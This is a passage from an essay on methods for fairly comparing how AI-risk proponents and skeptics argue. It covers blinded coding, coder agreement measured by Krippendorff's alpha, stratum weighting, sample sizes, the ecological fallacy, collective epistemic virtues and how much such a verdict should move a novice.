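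Matching works well for comparing proponents and skeptics in the same kind of job, but less well for describing a camp as a whole. If one camp contains more executives, and executives dodge objections more often, then its average member behaves worse, and a matched comparison will hide that.

To get scores out of 10, they could use five markers worth up to 2 points each: answering the best-known objection, correcting errors, stating uncertainty, describing opponents accurately, and disclosing interests. They should leave a marker blank for anyone who had no occasion to show it, and average the rest. They also have to decide which dates to cover and how many long and short statements to read per person, then choose the statements at random. If they publish this plan with a date on it, neither can quietly change it after seeing the scores.

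### Scoring statements without names

In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave ten coders 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and randomly labeled each statement with the name of one of four parties, or none. Coders rated a statement as friendlier to immigration when it carried the Greens' name and more hostile when it carried the far-right Freedom Party's. The names of the two centrist parties had no effect. If coders react to names in the AI dispute the same way, names with strong reputations, such as Yudkowsky's and Andreessen's, will distort scores more than an unknown professor's.

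The evidence from biology and medicine is more mixed. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* compares 83 pairs of similar experiments, one blind and one not. It reports that the non-blind experiment had the larger effect in 63 percent of pairs, and that the average difference was large (0.55 standard deviations). But *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials*, which covers 28 reviews of animal research, reports no overall difference between blind and non-blind assessment.

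The animal research helps to explain the conflict. In animal studies of stroke, blinding made no significant difference when researchers measured how much brain tissue had been destroyed, but it made a small one when they scored behavior. In animal studies of multiple sclerosis that scored behavior, assessment without blinding raised the average effect by about 40 percent, according to *Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)*. So blinding seems to matter most where observers have to use their judgment, and deciding whether a reply answers an objection takes a lot of judgment. Ruth and Anders can't leave the names in and correct for them later, because, as *Blinding in Clinical Trials* points out, no statistical technique reliably removes the bias.

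Language models need blinding too. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) repeated the Austrian experiment with four models from OpenAI and Meta. The Greens' name raised the chance of a positive rating by about 46 percentage points, compared with 22 for human coders, and even the centrist parties' names shifted the models' answers. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) asked four models how far they agreed with short texts. DeepSeek's model rated its agreement with one text supporting Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the stated author was "a person" and 0 percent when it was "a person from China". Newer models may behave differently, but removing the names takes little effort.

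Coders may still guess the names. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) asked reviewers at three computer science conferences to name an author of each anonymous paper if they thought they could. Between 74 and 90 percent of the reviews contained no correct guess, but when reviewers guessed, they were right 72 to 85 percent of the time.

Language models are better than people at guessing who wrote a paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave 20 researchers and a set of language models only each paper's title and abstract, along with five possible authors. The best model chose correctly 42 percent of the time and the researchers 11 percent. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time, so the human result is oddly low, and the models' true advantage is probably smaller than it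 looks.

Famous writers are the hardest to disguise. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of an unpublished draft but failed to identify friends who had published little under their own names. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers got the same result with a passage from his 2019 book. If the coders are language models or use them, blinding may fail for Hinton and LeCun but work for nearly everyone else.

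Rewriting the texts can make their authors harder for coders to identify. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an AI system that does this while keeping the meaning the same. Rewriting should work for markers that depend on content, such as whether a reply addresses the objection. It is riskier for stated uncertainty, because a rewrite that turns "I'd guess" into "probably" changes what the coder is supposed to score. Someone other than the coders would have to check the rewrites against the originals.

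Rewording a statement that AI will kill everyone cannot hide its author's camp. Ruth and Anders can recruit half of their coders from each camp and ask every coder to guess the author after scoring a statement. If coders from the two camps score the same statements differently, or if coders give more favorable scores to authors they recognize, Ruth and Anders should publish those differences along with the results.

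### Agreement between coders

At least two people have to score each statement, because one person's scores may reflect only their own taste. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, require coders to follow the same instructions and work independently. They also reject the percentage of matching scores as a measure of agreement. Suppose that each of two coders marks 10 percent of the statements, at random, as containing a correction. They will agree on 82 percent of the statements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) without having read any of them. Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for this:

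alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

If coders disagree on 9 percent of statements, and chance alone would produce disagreement on 18 percent, their alpha is only 0.5, even though 91 percent of their scores match.

Researchers often consider an alpha above 0.8 satisfactory and one above 0.667 good enough for tentative conclusions, although *Empathic Conversations* (2022) quotes a warning that these thresholds don't suit every study. Agreement on markers of epistemic conduct may well fall below both. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three trained coders look for signs of intellectual humility and arrogance in 350 Reddit posts. The coders discussed their disagreements and refined the definitions after each round, but their average agreement reached only 0.63 on Cohen's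 kappa, a related measure. They then went through all the posts again and agreed on an answer for each.

D'Alonzo and colleagues also dropped every label that applied to fewer than 1 percent of posts. Ruth and Anders shouldn't do the same, because public corrections are probably rare and are among the most informative things a person can do. They would do better to look for corrections in each person's whole record from the period, and to use the random statements for the other markers.

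Agreement can also depend on whom the coders are reading about. *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.67 for ratings of how much trust a sentence expressed in Donald Trump, and 0.50 for Barack Obama. For groups such as environmentalists and religious people, alpha never exceeded 0.41 for any quality the coders rated. Ruth and Anders should therefore report agreement separately for each camp, since coders might understand one side's arguments much better than the other's.

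### One set of scores, two verdicts

Suppose the coders have finished and each stratum has an average score out of 10. The strata are labeled only with letters and numbers here so that nobody can favor one. A stratum's share by prominence is its share of the camp's newspaper mentions, and its share by headcount is its share of the camp's members.

| Stratum | Average score | Share by prominence | Share by headcount |
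|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| P2 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| P3 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S1 | 7 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| S2 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| S3 | 3 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| S4 | 6 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Ruth and Anders calculate a camp's total by multiplying each stratum's score by its share and adding the results. Weighting by prominence gives the proponents 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.1 and the skeptics 4.9. Weighting by headcount gives the proponents 5.8 and the skeptics 6.35. The choice of weights therefore changes which camp scores higher, even though the conduct being judged is the same.

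Most of the reversal comes from S3, a few badly behaved people who receive 40 percent of the skeptics' newspaper mentions but make up only 5 percent of the camp. P3 affects the proponents' total in the same way, but less strongly.

No weighting is neutral. Even a plain average gives the strata equal weight, and it puts the proponents ahead by 5.67 to 5.5. The question Ruth and Anders stated at the start largely determines which weights to use. Prominence suits a question about what newspaper readers see, and headcount suits one about what members are like. They should still publish both totals and say where the order changes. If they blend the two sets of weights, the proponents lead only when prominence makes up more than about 73 percent.

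Readers can check all this only if they see the scores for each stratum, so these should come before any total. Readers can also use them to tell when the weights don't matter. If the worst stratum in one camp had outscored the best stratum in the other, no choice of weights could have reversed the camps' order.

Now suppose that P1 and S1 share one role, P2 and S2 a second, and P3 and S3 a third. The skeptics lead by 2 points in the first role, and the proponents lead by 2 points in the second and 1 point in the third. These differences are much larger than the gap between the totals, and probably more useful to someone deciding which executive or which professor to listen to.

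S4 has no counterpart among the proponents. This could easily happen in the AI dispute, where accelerationist investors may have no equivalent among proponents and forum theorists may have none among skeptics. Ruth and Anders should report S4's score separately and leave it out of the matched comparison. They can then give both camps the same weights, so that neither benefits from having more people in a role where everyone behaves well. The skeptics lead 6.3 to 5.8 when both camps are weighted by the proponents' headcount shares, but the proponents lead 5.1 to 4.8 when both are weighted by the proponents' prominence shares. The order still depends on the weights because neither camp does better in every role.

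### Five names or sixty-three

The invented scores have no margin of error, but real ones would. Suppose that scores within each camp have a standard deviation of 2 and that one camp really does behave better by 1 point. If Ruth and Anders draw five people at random from each camp, the standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of the error due to the luck of the draw, will be

√(2²/5 + 2²/5) ≈ 1.26

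The typical error is therefore larger than the gap they are trying to find, and the worse camp will come out ahead about 21 percent of the time. Researchers usually accept a difference only if one that large would appear less than 5 percent of the time between camps that were alike. By that rule, Ruth and Anders would need a gap of about 2.5 points, which they would see only about 12 percent of the time. When they did, they would almost always be overestimating the real gap of 1 point by a factor of at least 2.5.

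To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of d points at the 5 percent level, they need this many people from each camp:

n = 2 × s² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here s is the standard deviation, 1.96 comes from the 5 percent rule, and 0.84 comes from the 80 percent chance. With s = 2 and d = 1, n is about 63. Halving the gap quadruples the number, to about 250. To detect the gaps in the invented example, they would need about 210 people per side for the headcount gap of 0.55 and nearly 1,600 for the prominence gap of 0.2.

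Stratifying somewhat reduces the number of people needed. If the strata differ as much as they do in the invented table, and Ruth and Anders sample each in proportion to its headcount, a sample of about 40 people per side is enough to detect a gap of 1 point, because differences between strata no longer add to the error. But only two of the 40 skeptics would then come from S3, the stratum that matters most to the total by prominence. Ruth and Anders should sample extra people from S3 and reduce each person's weight to compensate. If a stratum has only eight members, they can score all eight.

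These figures assume that everyone's score is exact, but a few statements give only a rough idea of how a person behaves. Suppose that the scores for one person's statements have a standard deviation of 3. If Ruth and Anders read ten statements from each person, they would need about 77 people per side instead of 63, or about 770 statements. If they read one from each person, they would need about 204 people per side, but only 204 statements. For most markers, it is therefore more efficient to add people than to read more statements from each person.

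### A version for one reader

Few novices have time for any of this. D'Alonzo and colleagues estimate that coding their 350 posts took at least 40 hours, or about seven minutes per post. At that rate, coding ten statements from each of 126 people would take about 144 hours, and essays take longer to code than Reddit posts. D'Alonzo and colleagues also built an automatic classifier from a language model, but it marked about 40 percent of the humble posts and about 40 percent of the arrogant ones as neutral. Errors like these pull everyone's scores toward the middle, which makes a real difference between the camps harder to see.

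One reader could do a much smaller comparison in an evening:

1. Write down a narrow question about one role, such as whether academics who discuss AI catastrophe in newspapers answer the best-known objection to their view. Write down the objection for each side too, preferably as someone on the other side would put it.
2. Search one newspaper archive for academics on both sides who wrote about the subject in the last two years, and number the names.
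3. Pick five from each side with a random number generator, and keep them even if they turn out to be dull.
4. Take the longest article by each person. Ask a friend to remove names and employers and shuffle the articles.
5. Mark each article as a pass or a fail, with a one-sentence reason, before finding out who wrote it.
6. List all ten results before adding them up, then check whether leaving out any one person changes which side is ahead.

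With only ten articles, luck could easily explain a result in which four of the five proponents pass and only one of the five skeptics does. If the camps were alike and five of the ten articles passed, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still appear about one time in five. The result also can't be extended to executives, to academics who don't write for newspapers, or to markers the reader didn't check.

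The exercise can still correct a sweeping claim. For example, a single skeptic who answers objections refutes the claim that skeptics never do.

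## What a verdict on a whole camp can support

Suppose Ruth and Anders carry out the whole procedure with enough people and find that one camp really does behave better, by 1 point out of 10. Anders concludes that this camp is probably right about AI, and that he can trust any of its members more than their opponents. Ruth now thinks they should never have graded camps. Her argument goes like this:

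1. Epistemic conduct belongs to individuals. A person answers an objection or dodges it, and a camp does neither.
2. Members of the same camp differ from one another more than the camps differ on average.
3. A claim can be true even if the people who defend it argue badly.
4. So a camp verdict is weak evidence about any one member, and weak evidence about the camp's claim.

Nobody has measured how much conduct varies within either AI camp, so the claim about variation is an assumption. It is very likely true, though, since each camp includes professors, executives and bloggers.

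### What an average reveals about one member

Suppose scores within each camp have a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier sample-size calculation. If the camps' average scores differ by 1 point, a random member of the better camp will outscore a random member of the other only about 64 times in 100. If the camps are the same size, camp membership accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in scores.

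The camp average is still the best guess about a stranger, but it loses its value quickly once Anders starts reading. Suppose that the scores for one person's statements have a standard deviation of 3. After reading n statements, he should give the camp average a weight of

3² / (3² + 2² × n)

and give the rest to what he has read. After ten statements the weight is 0.18. If he reads ten statements by a member of each camp and both people earn the same marks, he should expect them to differ by only 0.18 points.

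Robinson (1950), in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, used the 1930 US census to show how badly group averages can mislead people about individuals. Across nine regions of the country, the percentage of residents born abroad correlated at −0.619 with the percentage who were illiterate, so regions with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Among individuals the correlation was positive (0.118), since about 10 percent of foreign-born people were illiterate, compared with 3 percent of the native-born. The usual explanation is that immigrants settled mostly where other people were well educated. Robinson also found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.946 across the regions but only 0.203 among individuals.

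Inferring a relation among individuals from a relation among groups later became known as the ecological fallacy. A reader of Ruth and Anders's totals could easily commit it. Imagine that they report these figures for two camps of equal size:

| | Academics | Everyone else | Camp average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camp A | 60 percent of members, average score 6 | 40 percent, average score 7 | 6.4 |
| Camp B | 30 percent of members, average score 4 | 70 percent, average score 5 | 4.7 |

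In both camps, academics score a point lower than other people, which Ruth and Anders can see because they scored individuals. A reader who saw only the camp averages and the shares of academics might conclude that academics argue better, because the camp with more academics scores higher.

### When the argument makes the arguer irrelevant

Ruth could defend her claim about badly defended truths by citing Yudkowsky, one of the people whose conduct observers most often judge. *Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who hears only the claims should believe the geologist much more readily. But if both then present equally good technical arguments, and their references check out, the geologist keeps at best a minor advantage.

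Yudkowsky explains this with a chain of causes. A sprinkler runs for 10 percent of the night, and while it runs there is a 90 percent chance that the sidewalk is slippery. Someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery sidewalk at 9 percent. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is running should say 90 percent, and learning that it is also night should not change her answer. Knowing about the sprinkler "screens off" the night. Similarly, if a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and these arguments persuade experts. So for a listener who fully knows the arguments,

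P(claim is true | argument, expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

Conduct matters in this model because it affects how closely a person's beliefs follow the arguments. But a reader who can evaluate Carlsmith's six premises for herself gains little from knowing how Carlsmith treats his critics.

Yudkowsky's argument applies only if the listener can understand the technical case, which is otherwise "just impressive noises" to her. He also always gives authority a little weight, because a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that nobody has mentioned. Robin Hanson objected in the comments that people rarely present full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and that the arguments presented are often a small fraction of what convinced the people making them. Yudkowsky named global warming as an exception because, he wrote, so many observations bear on it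 that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to choose an authority.

AI catastrophe is probably another exception for most readers. A novice can't evaluate the technical arguments, as Goldman and Anderson both assume, so for her the arguments don't screen off the conduct of the people who make them. That conduct is still evidence, and Ruth has shown only that it is weak.

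Conduct also bears more directly on some claims than on others. Some skeptics hold that proponents argue badly for the risk, without saying whether it is real. If proponents scored poorly on answering objections, that would directly support this claim but would be only indirect evidence that the risk is negligible.

### Deference and shared habits

Anders could reply that people defer to camps in practice, whether or not they should. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied the AI safety community, which overlaps heavily with the proponents. According to a summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they noted that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation and that a relatively small group has an outsized influence on policy. If people are going to trust or distrust camps anyway, it is better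 that they judge from a fair sample than from the names they happen to remember. But people's deference to camps doesn't make a camp's conduct a good guide to the truth.

Anders could also argue that members of a camp share norms, venues and incentives, so their conduct is correlated. Ahmed and colleagues describe how ideas spread in the AI safety community through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. People who learned to argue on the same forum may well have picked up the same habits, whether good ones, such as putting probabilities on forecasts, or bad ones. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that researchers worried about existential risk may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own intellectual ecosystem.

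Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how separate two of these networks are. They analyzed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from 12 conferences and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined people within the same field. The fields may be less separate than this, because about half of the 4,564 authors in their network used keywords from both. The fields also differ from the camps, since much safety research concerns ordinary reliability and ethics scholars are only one group of skeptics.

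Neither study measured conduct. Any correlation in conduct within a camp is just another way of describing the gap between the camps. In the example with a 1-point gap, the scores of two members of the same camp have a correlation of only about 0.06. The correlation could be much higher within one forum or laboratory, but that would justify a verdict on that forum or laboratory, not on everyone who shares its members' opinion about AI.

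A camp is also harder to judge when its members' conduct is correlated. If the correlation among users of one forum is 0.3, scoring 20 of them provides about as much evidence about the whole camp as scoring three people chosen independently.

### Virtues that belong to a group

Ruth's claim that conduct belongs to individuals can also be disputed. People describe juries as fair-minded and research teams as thorough, and they don't always mean that each member is. Lahroodi (2007), in *Collective Epistemic Virtues*, argues that accounts that reduce a group's virtues to those of its members are either too weak or too strong. He imagines a church committee whose members are individually open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because each wants the others to think he follows the church's line.

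In *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, Fricker (2009) thinks an individualist could explain this case by saying that each member behaves out of character at meetings. She prefers the example of an amateur dramatics society whose committee members are all privately tired of the society taking up their parking spaces. As committee members, they are still committed to its survival. They hold this commitment only in that role, so it can't be a sum of their private attitudes.

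Fricker bases her own account on the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's idea of joint commitment, in which people openly commit to doing something as a body. On this account, a research team is thorough as a group if its members jointly commit to thoroughness because it is good, and if the team reliably achieves it. Lahroodi doubts that a model of this kind can work, partly because people who make a joint commitment know about it, whereas a person can have a virtue, such as modesty, without knowing it. Fricker answers that the members must know what they have committed to, but need not think of it as a virtue or know that they are good at it.

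Even on Fricker's account, the AI camps don't seem to have virtues of their own. People who make a joint commitment can demand an explanation from anyone who breaks it, as the research team can when a member skips an experiment that everyone agreed to repeat. If Andreessen ignores an objection, Bender can criticize him as anyone else could, but she can't accuse him of breaking an agreement among skeptics, because they never made one. In *Three models for collective intellectual virtues*, de Ridder (2022) also considers groups without such a commitment, but only more or less stable ones that intentionally work together toward a common goal. Anthropic and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute fit that description, but proponents as a whole don't.

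Organizations need more than good rules to be virtuous. Fricker calls an institution's procedures a skeleton, which has no virtues until people bring it to life. If a laboratory has a policy of publishing its failures, an observer should give it credit only after seeing it publish some. De Ridder puts more emphasis on how rules can improve people's behavior. When a research team registers its hypotheses before collecting data, its members find it harder to invent a hypothesis that fits the results, even if they are tempted to.

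Individual vices can also help a group. De Ridder describes work by Paul Smart, who argues that stubborn or biased people can stop a group from settling too early on a poor answer. Fricker imagines a debating society whose members are all prejudiced, but in opposite directions, so that the debate as a whole is neutral. She wouldn't call this neutrality a virtue, because it is accidental. Still, Anders has another reason to be careful about inferring truth from good conduct, since a camp with some dogmatic members may explore ideas that more agreeable people would have dropped.

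"Proponents are careful" or "skeptics are careful" can therefore only mean that most people in that camp are careful. Fricker compares such a claim to saying that people who choose Swedish cars are safety conscious.

### Answering for the worst members

Some critics would say that a camp is responsible for its worst members if it rewards them or fails to correct them. This view has some merit. Lackey (2018), in *The Duty to Object*, argues that people have a duty to object to false or unwarranted statements. For example, someone who hears a colleague accused of plagiarism, and knows the accusation is only a rumor, seems obliged to say so.

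But members of a camp don't share the blame equally. Fricker distinguishes people who lead a group's bad behavior from "passengers", who go along with it, and "stowaways", who belong to the group but take no part. One of her examples is a police force with a culture of racist jokes. An officer who refuses to join in is a stowaway and doesn't share the collective blame. Similarly, a proponent who never endorsed a colleague's wild prediction isn't to blame for it unless she knew about it and was in a position to object.

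To show that a camp rewards or tolerates bad conduct more than its rival does, a critic would need evidence of four things:

- the fault was public, and clear enough for informed members of the camp to recognize;
- members who could have corrected it knew about it;
- they then praised, funded or promoted the person, or said nothing when they had a good opportunity to object;
- an equally thorough search found that the other camp treated similar faults differently.

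Each camp has at least one member who publicly criticized another. Among proponents, Garfinkel took the danger seriously but still published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. After others objected to one of his examples, he wrote that he would qualify it further or leave it out. Among skeptics, Gebru criticized LeCun in June 2020, after an image program turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. LeCun attributed the result to the training data, and Gebru replied that many scholars had already explained why the harm done by machine learning can't be reduced to biased data.

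The two cases don't match closely, because Gebru and LeCun were not arguing about extinction and probably didn't see themselves as on the same side. But both are counterexamples to the claim that a camp never corrects its own members. To compare how often the camps do this, a critic should list similar public errors from each and count how many a fellow member corrected.

A low count would still be hard to interpret, because silence has many causes. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that when someone makes a claim in a conversation, we are entitled to assume that people who stay silent accept it, unless there is a special reason not to. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, gives five common reasons why this assumption fails:

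- People save their objections for occasions when others will listen.
- People with little power or status may be unable to object, or may pay a high price for it.
- Some people are shy, and some cultures discourage open disagreement.
- Silence can express disapproval as well as approval.
- People are often busy, tired or thinking about something else.

Goldberg can treat all of these as exceptions to his rule. Lackey replies that exceptions should be unusual, while these reasons for silence are common and other people usually can't tell which one applies. The assumption is even weaker for social media, where most members of a camp will never have seen a particular post.

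Lackey also argues that a person's duty to object depends partly on their social status. If a moderator asks Hinton or LeCun about an ally's false claim and he avoids the question, that is much better evidence of tolerance than the silence of a doctoral student whose funder admires the ally. Rewards are even better evidence, because someone has to decide to give them, but they may be for something other than the conduct in question. Hinton's Nobel Prize, for instance, was for his work on neural networks, not his forecasts. When a reward does encourage bad conduct, the funder, editor or conference organizer who gave it is responsible.

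### How far a verdict should move a novice

Suppose a novice thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the proponents are right that AI risk deserves a large effort now. Suppose also that 55 percent of people on the side that is right answer objections well, compared with 50 percent on the other side. She picks a proponent at random and finds that he answers objections well. The likelihood ratio is 0.55 / 0.50, or 1.1, so she should raise her estimate from 50 to about 52 percent.

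Repeating this calculation for every well-behaved proponent she finds would treat them as independent evidence about AI, which they may not be. Twenty of them would give a ratio of 1.1 to the power of 20, or about 6.7, and raise her estimate to 87 percent. But all 20 may answer objections well because they attended similar universities or learned to argue on the same forum, which could happen whether or not they are right. Finding more of them makes her more confident that proponents behave well, but no more confident that well-behaved camps are usually right.

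It is safer to treat the whole camp verdict as one piece of evidence. Let q be how often the side that is right also behaves better, in disputes like this one. If p is the novice's starting estimate and the comparison favors the proponents, her new estimate should be

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

The comparison may be wrong about which camp behaved better. If it is right only 80 percent of the time, she should replace q with 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q). All of these numbers are invented, because nobody seems to have measured q.

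| How often the side that is right behaves better | Starting at 10 percent | Starting at 50 percent | Starting at 50 percent, with a comparison that is right 80 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 12 percent | 55 percent | 53 percent |
| 60 percent | 14 percent | 60 percent | 56 percent |
| 75 percent | 25 percent | 75 percent | 65 percent |

If good conduct is only a slight sign of being right, the verdict should barely change her mind. In the first row, a perfect comparison of every proponent with every skeptic would move her estimate from 50 percent to at most 55 percent if it favored the proponents, or to no lower than 45 percent if it favored the skeptics.

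Researchers could try to estimate q from disputes that evidence has since settled, such as the one over continental drift. Coders who didn't know which side had won would score statements that each side made before the answer was known. In the meantime, a novice who moves from 50 to 80 percent because one camp behaves better is assuming that the better-behaved side is right at least four times out of five.
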